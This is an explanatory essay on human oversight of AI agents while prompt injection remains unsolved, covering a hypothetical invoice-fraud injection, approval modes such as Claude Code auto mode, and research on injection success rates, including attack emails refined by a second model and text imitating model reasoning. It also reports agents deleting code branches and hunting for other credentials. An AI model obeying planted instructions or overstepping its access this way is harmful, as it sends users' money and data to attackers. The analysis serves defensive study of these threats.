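# How much human oversight AI agents need while prompt injection remains unsolved

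## AI agents, prompt injection and the forms of human oversight

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by using tools, such as email, a web browser or a command line, over many steps. People connect agents to their mailboxes, files and bank accounts, and the agents can then do whatever that access allows. Agents also read text that strangers wrote, in incoming mail, web pages, shared documents and code. Strangers can put instructions in that text, and agents sometimes follow them. This is called prompt injection, and no known method reliably prevents it. Developers, security researchers and governments disagree about how closely people should supervise agents while the problem remains unsolved.

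### How an agent works

The word "agent" has no standard definition, as Lassiter and Bent point out in *Defining AI Agents* (2026). In defining it, OpenAI emphasizes that the system works independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and tool use. Anthropic's wording is more useful for security because it implies that no programmer fixed the sequence of steps in advance.

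A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox or move money by itself. To call a tool, it writes a short structured request that names a function and the values to pass to it, such as "read message" and a message number. The ordinary software around the model, called the harness, checks the request against the agent's permissions, runs it and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on steps, cost or time. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical agent as a model operating inside a harness, because the harness determines what the model can reach and what it may do there.

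At each step, the model's only input is its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. The window holds the developer's instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier tool calls as one long sequence. When the agent opens a stranger's email, that text is added to the same sequence as the user's request.

A single request can lead an agent to make many tool calls. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a test environment with a simulated office, messaging service, travel agency and bank, where some of the 97 tasks take up to 18 tool calls. In such a task, the model makes a dozen or more choices that the user never sees between typing the request and getting an answer. In the widely used ReAct design, the model makes each choice only after seeing the last result, so nobody has a list of the calls in advance.

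### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Willison (2022) named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, in response to an experiment by Riley Goodside. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence was an instruction to ignore those directions and print a taunt, which the model did. He got the same result after adding a warning that the text might contain directions designed to trick the model. In a direct injection like this one, the attacker is the person typing. The attacker's potential gain is fairly limited. For example, they might get a translation service to write nonsense or reveal its developer's instructions.

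In indirect injection, the kind that matters for agents, the attacker leaves instructions in material that the system will read while working for someone else, without touching the system directly. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the idea and showed that it worked on real products. Hidden text on a web page could steer the Bing chatbot when a user opened the chatbot beside that page. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve it for interview.

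*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The source has no authority to direct the agent, but its text influences the agent's behaviour anyway.

Planted text does not have to look like a command. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The email contains no instruction to ignore anything. Whether it is an attack depends on whether the department head approved the refund. The agent cannot determine this from the email alone, but if it disregards every such statement, it will also disregard the true ones.

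### The confused deputy

This kind of failure predates language models. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler was allowed to write there, the operating system permitted the write, and the billing records were lost.

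Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and could not keep them apart. Hardy favoured attaching each permission to its request, so that users could pass on only the rights they had. David C places language models in the same category as the compiler but calls them "inherently confusable", because they do not firmly separate instructions from data, so the classical fix may not be available.

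### From a supplier's message to a payment

An AI agent at a hypothetical firm handles email and invoices. It can search the mailbox, open attachments, look up and edit supplier records, and submit payments through the firm's bank. The bookkeeper asks it to pay the invoices that are due.

The assistant searches the inbox and opens a message from a parts supplier, then the attached invoice, then the matching order in the accounting system. The goods and the amount on the invoice match the order. The invoice is genuine, but an attacker has broken into the supplier's mailbox and added a paragraph to the message. In it, the attacker writes that the supplier has changed banks, gives a new account number, asks for the supplier's record to be updated before payment, and claims that the recipient's finance department has already approved the change.

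The harness places that paragraph in the context window with everything else. If the injection works, the model's next output is a call that replaces the account number in the supplier's record. The harness confirms that the assistant may edit supplier records and runs the call. The next call submits the payment with the correct supplier name, amount and invoice number, but the attacker's account. The assistant then marks the invoice as paid and tells the bookkeeper it is done. Nobody stole a password, and the harness enforced its permissions correctly. Like Hardy's compiler, the assistant used its authority for someone who had none.

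Criminals already commit this fraud against human clerks, and it is known as business email compromise. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) put losses from it at $3 billion in 2025, second only to investment fraud. A clerk can defeat it by phoning the supplier on a number already on file. The banking tests in AgentDojo are close to the same fraud against an agent. The user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker plants instructions to send as much money as possible to another account. Six cyber security agencies from five countries describe a related case in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). In their hypothetical example, a procurement agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts, and an attacker who gets in through a minor tool uses that access to approve payments without setting off an alert.

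### The forms of oversight

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) defines oversight as supervising agents so that people can recognise and deal with their failures. Engineers have graded the division of work between people and machines for decades. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlling undersea vehicles. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

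Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as something a developer chooses, so even a very capable agent can be required to ask before every step. They distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. An agent that can use only a calculator may run all day unsupervised and do little damage. A firm worried about its invoice assistant can therefore involve a person more often or take tools away. The forms of oversight below differ in how often and when a person is involved, and are listed from most involvement to least.

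**Approving every action.** Before each tool call, the harness shows the person the name of the tool and the values it will receive, then waits for approval. In the invoice case, the bookkeeper would see the request to replace the account number before the change was made, in time to stop the fraud. But that request would come after prompts for a search and several harmless reads, and a batch of forty invoices would produce a few hundred prompts. Few products ask for approval of every action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks by default before it runs commands or modifies files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

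**Approving a plan.** The person reviews the intended steps before the work starts and can remove some or ask for changes. When the bookkeeper reads the plan, the assistant has not yet opened the supplier's message, so the plan lists only unobjectionable steps, such as "match invoices to orders, pay those due". Approval stops the fraud only if the harness then refuses any step outside the plan, such as an edit to a supplier's record. Otherwise, the attacker's paragraph can still change what the assistant does next.

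**Approving only certain actions.** The firm decides beforehand which actions need a person's approval, and the harness lets the rest through. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, this person is the approver. Zhou and colleagues list sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence as typical reasons to pause. How well the check works depends largely on which actions the firm lists. If the list includes changes to payee details, the bookkeeper gets one prompt showing the old account and the new one, and can phone to check the change. If it includes only payments, the prompt arrives after the assistant has altered the record, and it shows a familiar name and the expected amount beside an account number that few people have memorized. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential, and how to keep approvers from rubber-stamping requests.

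A separate model can also make most of these decisions instead of a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, such a model reviews the riskier calls, and a person gets involved only after the model has refused three in a row or twenty in a session.

**Watching with the power to interrupt** means that a person follows the agent's actions live and can stop it, but the agent does not wait for permission. The person can prevent harm only after a worrying step appears and before its effect becomes final. For the invoice assistant, that may be the few seconds between the edit to the record and the payment. A person who misses the first bad payment may still prevent the next one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend live monitoring among other controls, but warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

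**Reviewing afterwards** means that the person sees results and logs once the agent has acted. This can still prevent harm where the action is reversible or has not yet taken effect. Anthropic's auto mode lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without a check by the automated reviewer, partly because programmers keep earlier versions and can review the changes. A person can also review payments that wait in a queue until the evening. Once the money has gone, the firm depends on the bank to get it back. The log may not help much, since it shows an authorised assistant updating a record and paying a known supplier.

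**No oversight.** Claude Code has a setting that turns off all permission prompts. At Feng and colleagues' top level of autonomy, the user is an observer who still has an activity log and an emergency off-switch, but these don't help if nobody is watching. The firm then learns of the fraud when the supplier asks for its money. Any protection must come from limits set earlier, such as a cap on payments or a bank block on new payees.

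Products let people switch between several of these forms without changing the model. Anthropic's documentation describes a key combination that cycles Claude Code through manual approval, automatic acceptance of edits, and planning. A firm can also combine forms within one job. The assistant might read mail unsupervised, while staff review its replies once a week and approve every change of payee.

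### Harm without an attacker

Anthropic lists four causes of dangerous actions by agents: prompt injection, overeager behaviour, honest mistakes and misaligned models. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would allow. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that deleted branches of code on a remote server after misreading an instruction, and another that hit a login error and began searching for other credentials. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by taking a shared resource for a test copy. A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests each model for it.

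An invoice assistant could pay a disputed bill to clear the queue, or pay the same bill twice, without any attacker involved. Completely solving prompt injection would not prevent these errors, so injection is not the only reason for oversight. Checking the action itself, whatever led to it, can catch errors that a filter looking only for planted text would miss.

One approach is to let agents act with little supervision, on the view that the burden of constant approvals outweighs the harm they prevent and that better models and automated checks will catch most errors and attacks. Another is to have a person approve every consequential action, such as a payment or a change of payee, for as long as a planted message can redirect an agent. A third is to design agents so that their actions are restricted after they read untrusted text, which would leave few actions needing approval.

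## The case for letting agents act with little supervision

The main advocates of this view are companies that build agents. Anthropic and OpenAI want an automated reviewer, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, to take over most approvals of individual actions from people. Both companies also offer a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and accounts the agent can reach, to contain whatever the reviewer misses. People still set the goal, look at the results, and can interrupt the agent.

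According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company would have refused a year earlier to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but now grants that access routinely. Its general reasoning is that as agents take on work that used to need a person or a team, people lose more by not using them, until that loss outweighs the risk, "as long as products can be made safe".

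### The cost of waiting

An agent that stops for permission does nothing until someone answers, so an hour's job takes until morning if the person has gone home. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and says that a "personal team of expert agents cannot halt production every few minutes" to ask whether it may fetch a web page. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. In four of those seven cases the agent found a safer route by itself, so only three of the 10,000 actions stopped for a person.

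Anthropic has a similar figure. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did when Claude Code asked for approval by default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, told Vorwerck about starting an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests (proposed code changes for others to review). Removing approval prompts almost inevitably lengthens the time between interruptions, so the ninefold increase is a poor measure of how much more work gets done.

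*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the agents that Anthropic employees direct interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked, and human attention had become the limit on what agents could produce. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, but *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the 80% as a share of delays.

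On either reading, the figure is weaker support for removing approvals than it looks, because "input" includes instructions, decisions and feedback as well as permission. Anthropic's staff already use automated review by default, so most of that waiting is probably for someone to say what to do next. Hochstein (2026) also points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study doesn't cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs very little, but the firm loses time on the job itself, which matters a lot for some jobs and hardly at all for others.

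Anthropic also reports, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of auto mode, because the mode was optional and the developers who turned it on probably included many who already relied heavily on agents and produced more code. Anthropic does not say whom it compared them with, or whether it adjusted for their earlier output. A count of pull requests also ignores their size and value. To measure the effect, Anthropic could have assigned the mode at random, or compared the change in output among developers who switched with the change among those who did not. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Their method accounts for fixed differences between people, but the study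 concerns AI tools in general, and approval prompts are a small part of those tools.

### How much autonomy users grant

Advocates also argue that models can already handle more than users let them do. The main evidence is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on whole sessions from Claude Code, a single product used mostly for programming, and on 998,481 separate tool calls from the company's public API, which customers use to build their own agents on Claude. Anthropic could not join the API calls into sessions. Claude classified the data because privacy constraints kept staff from inspecting it by hand.

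Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth, and Anthropic reasons that better models alone would have caused a jump at each release. It suggests that several factors may be at work, including growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product. It concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

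Turn lengths alone show how long users let the agent run, not whether longer turns would go well. Users may have had good reason to stop the agent when they did. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as Claude Code's user base doubled. Anthropic compares its figures with an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic says the two measures are not directly comparable, and METR's is based on how long a task takes a human, not how long the agent runs.

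Models have improved a good deal since then. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for two- to four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four- to eight-hour tasks, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The trend supports the advocates' case, but agents still completed fewer than half of the tasks in each group without intervention. OpenAI found that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes.

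Most agent actions are also low-risk. In Anthropic's API sample, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard. Requiring approval for every call would therefore mostly interrupt harmless work. Even so, 0.8% of that sample is about 8,000 calls, and a payment by the invoice assistant could also be irreversible.

### Reviewing work done at machine speed

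Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100, and the agent wrote about 2,400 words per turn. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Approving each action would make them review details they had chosen to delegate. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

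Advocates expect people to watch agents and step in when necessary, and argue that experienced users already do. In Anthropic's February data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic infers that experienced users still oversee the agent but do it differently. Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it.

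Anthropic concludes from this that requiring a person to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that policymakers should focus their rules on whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively.

The rise in interruptions is weak evidence of security, though. People who reach 750 sessions are those who kept using the product, and users who had serious problems with the agent may have left. Anthropic adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The reasons for interrupting matter more, and none of the five most common was a suspicion that someone had hijacked the agent. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive, at 17%. The next three were that the user had enough help to continue alone, wanted to take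 the next step personally, and had changed the requirements.

In its article on containment, Anthropic concedes that supervising agents by interrupting them can fail. Users must be technical and attentive enough to notice that something is going wrong, which gets harder as commands become more complex and people run several agents at once. The Nuro engineer usually has three or four sessions open and checks in when needed. If people can't keep up with approving agents' actions, they will also struggle to monitor them live. The speed of agents is therefore a better argument for automated checks than for human monitoring.

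### Users who switch protections off

A strict default protects only the people who keep it. Anthropic's August 2026 figures suggest that many do not:

- 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, which turns off permission prompts.
- 62% of users have either used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed commands that control a computer.
- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by June that allows some shell commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command, and that another 43% have rules that amount to almost the same thing, such as permission to run any Python program.

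Trębacz and colleagues found the same behaviour at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". They describe how approval prompts frustrate people, who then give the agent full access, write overly broad rules, or approve commands they do not understand. On this view, without an automated reviewer, commands would often get no review at all.

The 62% combines people who turned off every prompt with people who silenced one kind, so it does not show how many have ever worked without any prompts. The 25% is a share of sessions, so heavy users count for more. Anthropic's documentation recommends bypass mode only inside isolated containers and virtual machines, but the 25% does not distinguish sessions that ran there from sessions with access to someone's real files.

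Even with those qualifications, a quarter of sessions is a lot. It is good evidence against frequent prompts, but it does not show that people would disable a weekly prompt that appeared before a change of payee. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, against 3% of individual permission requests, so they do not approve everything automatically. An employer can also take the choice away. OpenAI (2026) describes settings that keep its employees' copies of Codex inside the sandbox and that employees cannot override. Individuals with their own accounts have no administrator to impose such settings.

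### Automated review becomes the default

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and made it generally available on 10 July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August, auto mode replaced manual approval as the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans, while Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By early December, *Choose a permission mode* listed it as the starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions in recent versions of Claude Code on all plans. Users and administrators can still choose another mode.

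Anthropic's justification for auto mode changed. In March, it presented the mode as a replacement for running without any checks. It reported that the automated reviewer had missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, and said that for someone who carefully approves every action, the mode was "arguably a regression". In August, the company compared the mode with an average user clicking through prompts, and cited a study in which paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and the automated reviewer caught 89%. Both comparisons can be right, but a default also reaches the careful minority, who may be worse off if they accept it. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

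OpenAI released its equivalent, Auto-review, in April 2026 as a mode that users can turn on. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the mode changes only the reviewer and keeps Codex's sandbox and its limits on files and networks. By the end of that month, the mode accounted for most of the Codex desktop app's token usage within OpenAI. Trębacz and colleagues want agents eventually to have the same permissions as employees, but say this is not the case today.

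### Ordinary reliability and deliberate attack

The success rates above come largely from ordinary tasks in which nobody was trying to make the agent fail. An attacker looks for an unusual input that makes the model fail, and can then reuse it. The invoice assistant could pay 10,000 genuine invoices correctly and still send money to a thief whenever a message contains a well-written malicious paragraph. Those 10,000 successes can't be used to estimate how likely that is. They may even make the firm less safe, because a long run of good results persuades people to stop checking.

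Advocates reply that resistance to attack has improved as well, and they cite a test commissioned by Anthropic in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude models running auto mode. They add that a reviewer that judges each proposed action can block harmful ones whatever caused them. They also say that critics compare automated review with an ideal person, when the actual person approves almost everything and might believe the supplier's message too.

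These are good arguments against making a person approve every step, but they do not make an automated reviewer dependable against an attacker. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands that the user had not authorised, and they do not expect systems of this kind to provide guarantees. An attacker who finds a message that gets past an automated reviewer can also try it on everyone who uses that reviewer, whereas human lapses vary from person to person.

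Anthropic accepts that defences inside the model will never be fully effective, so it puts most of its engineering effort into limiting what agents can reach. This is a better basis for reducing supervision, because the limits hold even when an injection succeeds. The approach suits programming, where most of the work can happen inside a sandbox and colleagues can test and review the code before release. It works much less well for the invoice assistant, which needs access to the bank to pay suppliers and would use that same access to make a fraudulent payment. Nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API sample were for software engineering, and the company says that checking an agent's work may take much more effort in law, medicine or finance.

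### The vendors' interest

Anthropic and OpenAI recommend independence for agents they sell, and agents that run longer use more of what the companies sell. In discussing an earlier Anthropic study, Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) observed that the company has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary. Both companies also hold the usage data and choose what to publish, and Anthropic classifies its data with its own model. Outsiders cannot check the 25% figure or repeat the measurements of turn length.

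In the vendors' favour, nobody else has data on this scale, and a company whose agent destroys customers' work will lose customers. Both vendors have also published results that hurt their case, including the 17% miss rate and OpenAI's account of its reviewer being misled. Some users with nothing to sell have reached similar conclusions. In *Permissions, Sandboxes, and Autonomous Agents*, the blogger paulgp reports using auto mode by default, but notes that this means relying on what Anthropic's developers have classified as risky.

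Vorwerck's article is promotional, and Anthropic chose the customers in it, but their examples still show where enthusiasts stop letting agents act unsupervised. The Nuro engineer uses auto mode for all his coding, but reads each review that Claude writes of a colleague's code before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. A cloud engineer at Gusto, a business software company, switches off auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks every tool call by hand, weighing the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake would be.

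## The case for human approval of consequential actions

Some researchers want to require a person to approve every consequential action, much as the Gusto engineer chooses to check every tool call on production systems. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) calls human judgment essential for high-stakes decisions. Vendors accept a version of this too. OpenAI lists confirmations before consequential actions among the controls it gives users, and eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* reports that OpenAI advises users to review an agent's actions before confirming them.

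The security argument for approval has five steps:

1. A language model does not enforce a boundary between instructions and data.
2. Attackers can therefore keep looking for wording that the model will obey.
3. A hijacked agent acts with its user's privileges.
4. Some of the actions that those privileges allow are irreversible.
5. Authority for such actions must therefore come from outside the model.

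### Instructions and data in one stream

David C's article for the National Cyber Security Centre compares prompt injection with an older attack, SQL injection. SQL is a language programs use to send commands to databases. A poorly written website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL into a search box can get the database to run it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder for the visitor's text and sends the text separately. The database works out the command's structure without the text, so it treats anything the visitor types, even "delete all customers", as data and not as part of the command.

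David C argues that a language model has nowhere to put such a placeholder. It takes in the recruiter's instruction and the applicant's CV as one series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. A developer can wrap the CV in markers and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. But the markers are also tokens, and their effect depends on what the model learned in training. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection.

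One objection is that a model could learn to tell reliably whose instructions to follow, even though nobody built that distinction in. People mostly know to follow their manager's orders rather than a stranger's, even though they hear both in the same way.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how well models have learned to tell where text comes from. Developers mark each stretch of text with a role tag, showing whether it comes from the developer, the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. The researchers wrapped the same passages of web text in each kind of tag, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity which tag was present. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then put user-written text inside tool tags, which is roughly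 what happens when an agent reads a planted command on a web page. In four open models, the probe still gave this text a 76% to 88% probability of being the user's, because the models were relying mainly on how the text sounded.

The same measure predicted whether attacks would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the researchers varied the text around a fixed command. The attack succeeded 2% of the time where the probe measured the least confusion and 70% where it measured the most. Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist familiar attacks by recognising them, not by tracking where the text came from. If so, developers have to anticipate each new kind of attack separately, and a model that has learned to treat requests to upload files as suspicious will treat the user's own requests the same way.

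Ye and colleagues ran their probes only on models of 20 to 120 billion parameters and leave larger ones to future work. They also leave open how to train a model that keeps roles apart. Their results are good evidence that some current models do not enforce the boundary between roles, but they don't show that no model could.

### Searching for wording that works

A model that resists attacks by recognising them can still be fooled by one it does not recognise. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, since there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. Ye and colleagues tested OpenAI models from 2025, and all but one obeyed a plain command planted in a web page in 2% of trials or fewer. Adding text that imitated the model's own reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%. OpenAI has said that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'"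 (Fortune, 2025).

An attacker who is free to search for a working injection may still find none, though, and the search has become much harder. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which about 2,000 people tried to extract a secret by email from an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. All 6,000 attempts failed. Willison, who is generally sceptical of such defences, takes this as a sign that the labs' training works. He also quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic calling the later Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet".

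Those 6,000 emails would put the true success rate below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence, only if they were a random sample of future attacks. They are not, because a serious attacker may have more skill, time or money than volunteers in a challenge. Willison similarly writes that the failures are no guarantee against a more sophisticated approach.

An attacker's search for a prompt injection that works can also be detected. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. During the email challenge, Google suspended the account because so many messages arrived. Detection is less likely when attackers can buy the same product and test attacks on their own copy, since the victim may receive only the message that worked.

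### False claims that look like true ones

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that the problem would remain even if models could separate instructions from data perfectly. In the invoice case, a model could treat the attacker's paragraph strictly as data and still be misled, because an assistant that handles invoices has to act on the data in them.

Their analysis draws on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions it may be shared. A laboratory can properly send a patient's test results to a doctor, but not to the patient's employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five questions to an agent's actions. Changing a supplier's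 account number is appropriate if the request comes from the supplier and the firm has approved it.

An attacker can therefore give a false answer to any of these questions that would justify the action if it were true. As with the refund email, the agent cannot tell the false answer from a true one without outside evidence. Even when the agent has all five answers right, the attacker can mislead it about whether the action serves the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email asking the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. Confirming helps the user if this is true, but an attacker could have made it up to get the agent to confirm.

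They also prove a formal version. Suppose the message could be from a supplier that really has changed banks or from a thief, and everything the agent can observe, including the results of any checks it has made, is identical in both cases. Whatever rule the agent follows, it must then make the update with the same probability, *p*, in both cases. Its chance of wrongly helping the thief is *p*, and its chance of wrongly refusing the supplier is 1 − *p*. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. For example, an agent that makes the update 30% of the time pays the thief in 30% of the frauds and refuses 70% of the genuine requests.

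The theorem assumes that such a pair of situations exists. Whether one does in a given deployment depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker controls. The theorem also does not determine which actions are appropriate. If a trusted source can tell the agent which situation it is in, the theorem no longer applies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian name three ways to get this information: cryptographic proof of who sent a message, a check against outside records, and asking the user. They argue informally that each method covers only some of the claims an attacker could invent, and that a fully autonomous agent will therefore always face the trade-off in some situations.

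The theorem also doesn't account for what each error costs. Suppose a fraudulent change of account costs the firm $50,000, and delaying a genuine one costs $50 in staff time and apologies. Refusing is then cheaper if more than about one in a thousand such requests are fraudulent. At these costs, the firm can accept many wrong refusals, especially if a refusal only means that someone phones the supplier. The trade-off is much harder for an agent that mostly acts on outsiders' claims, such as one that handles refunds.

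Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested the idea on an email assistant. They built 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause, which in one version falsely claimed that the assistant already had authority to act. They measured how well two detectors from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, told the versions apart by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless email. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59. They had little chance of doing well, because they look for phrases typical of injections, which the researchers had kept out of the emails, and they had no access to the user's request. They may still catch cruder attacks.

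Training against injection did not help here either. When the user had asked only for a summary or a similar task, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54% of the emails containing a false claim of authority. SecAlign, a version of the model trained to resist injection, replied to 88%. Both models replied to the neutral emails nearly as often, so they were mostly disregarding the user's limits whether or not an email contained a false claim.

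In another experiment, a second model wrote attack emails to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and revised them in response to feedback. The original emails had succeeded in 0.67% of cases. The second model's emails succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, and its first attempt was enough in 61.4%. Without further changes, the best of these emails also succeeded in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. An attacker who has refined emails on one model may therefore not need access to the victim's model.

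These conditions favoured the attacker, who could read the assistant's instructions and had up to 45 tries per scenario, with a judge explaining after each one what had gone wrong. An attack counted as successful if the assistant sent an email without permission, which is much less serious than making a payment. The developers' instructions also told the assistant not to ask the user whether to send, so the experiment doesn't measure how much asking would help.

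### Acting with the user's privileges

David C describes the worst case as the damage an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. With some products, the attacker could do most of what the user can do online. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a browser agent that clicks and types "just as you would", with the same context and data.

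A chatbot with too much authority can be dangerous even without prompt injection. Willison describes how attackers took over prominent Instagram accounts in 2026 by asking Meta's support chatbot to link the accounts to a new email address. This worked because Meta had let the chatbot complete the whole account recovery process.

However, developers choose these privileges and could choose smaller ones. David C cites a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. A successful injection would then gain the attacker nothing. For example, an assistant that has read a stranger's email to the firm would have no right to edit supplier records, because the stranger has no such right.

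The rule also makes the agent much less useful. According to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, the rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". The invoice assistant has to read suppliers' messages to pay them, but under this rule it could no longer pay anyone after reading one. Human approval is one way round this. The assistant prepares the payment, and a person with the authority to make it decides whether to go ahead.

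### Actions that cannot be reversed

A bank may fail to recover a stolen payment, and nobody can undo a file leak. Even after the 6,000 failed attempts, Willison would not recommend a production system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage.

Whether an action is irreversible also depends partly on how a firm designs its systems. A firm can hold payments until the evening, cap their size or keep backups of its records. Each of these measures makes a potentially permanent loss smaller or temporary. The case for requiring human approval weakens as fewer of the agent's actions are irreversible.

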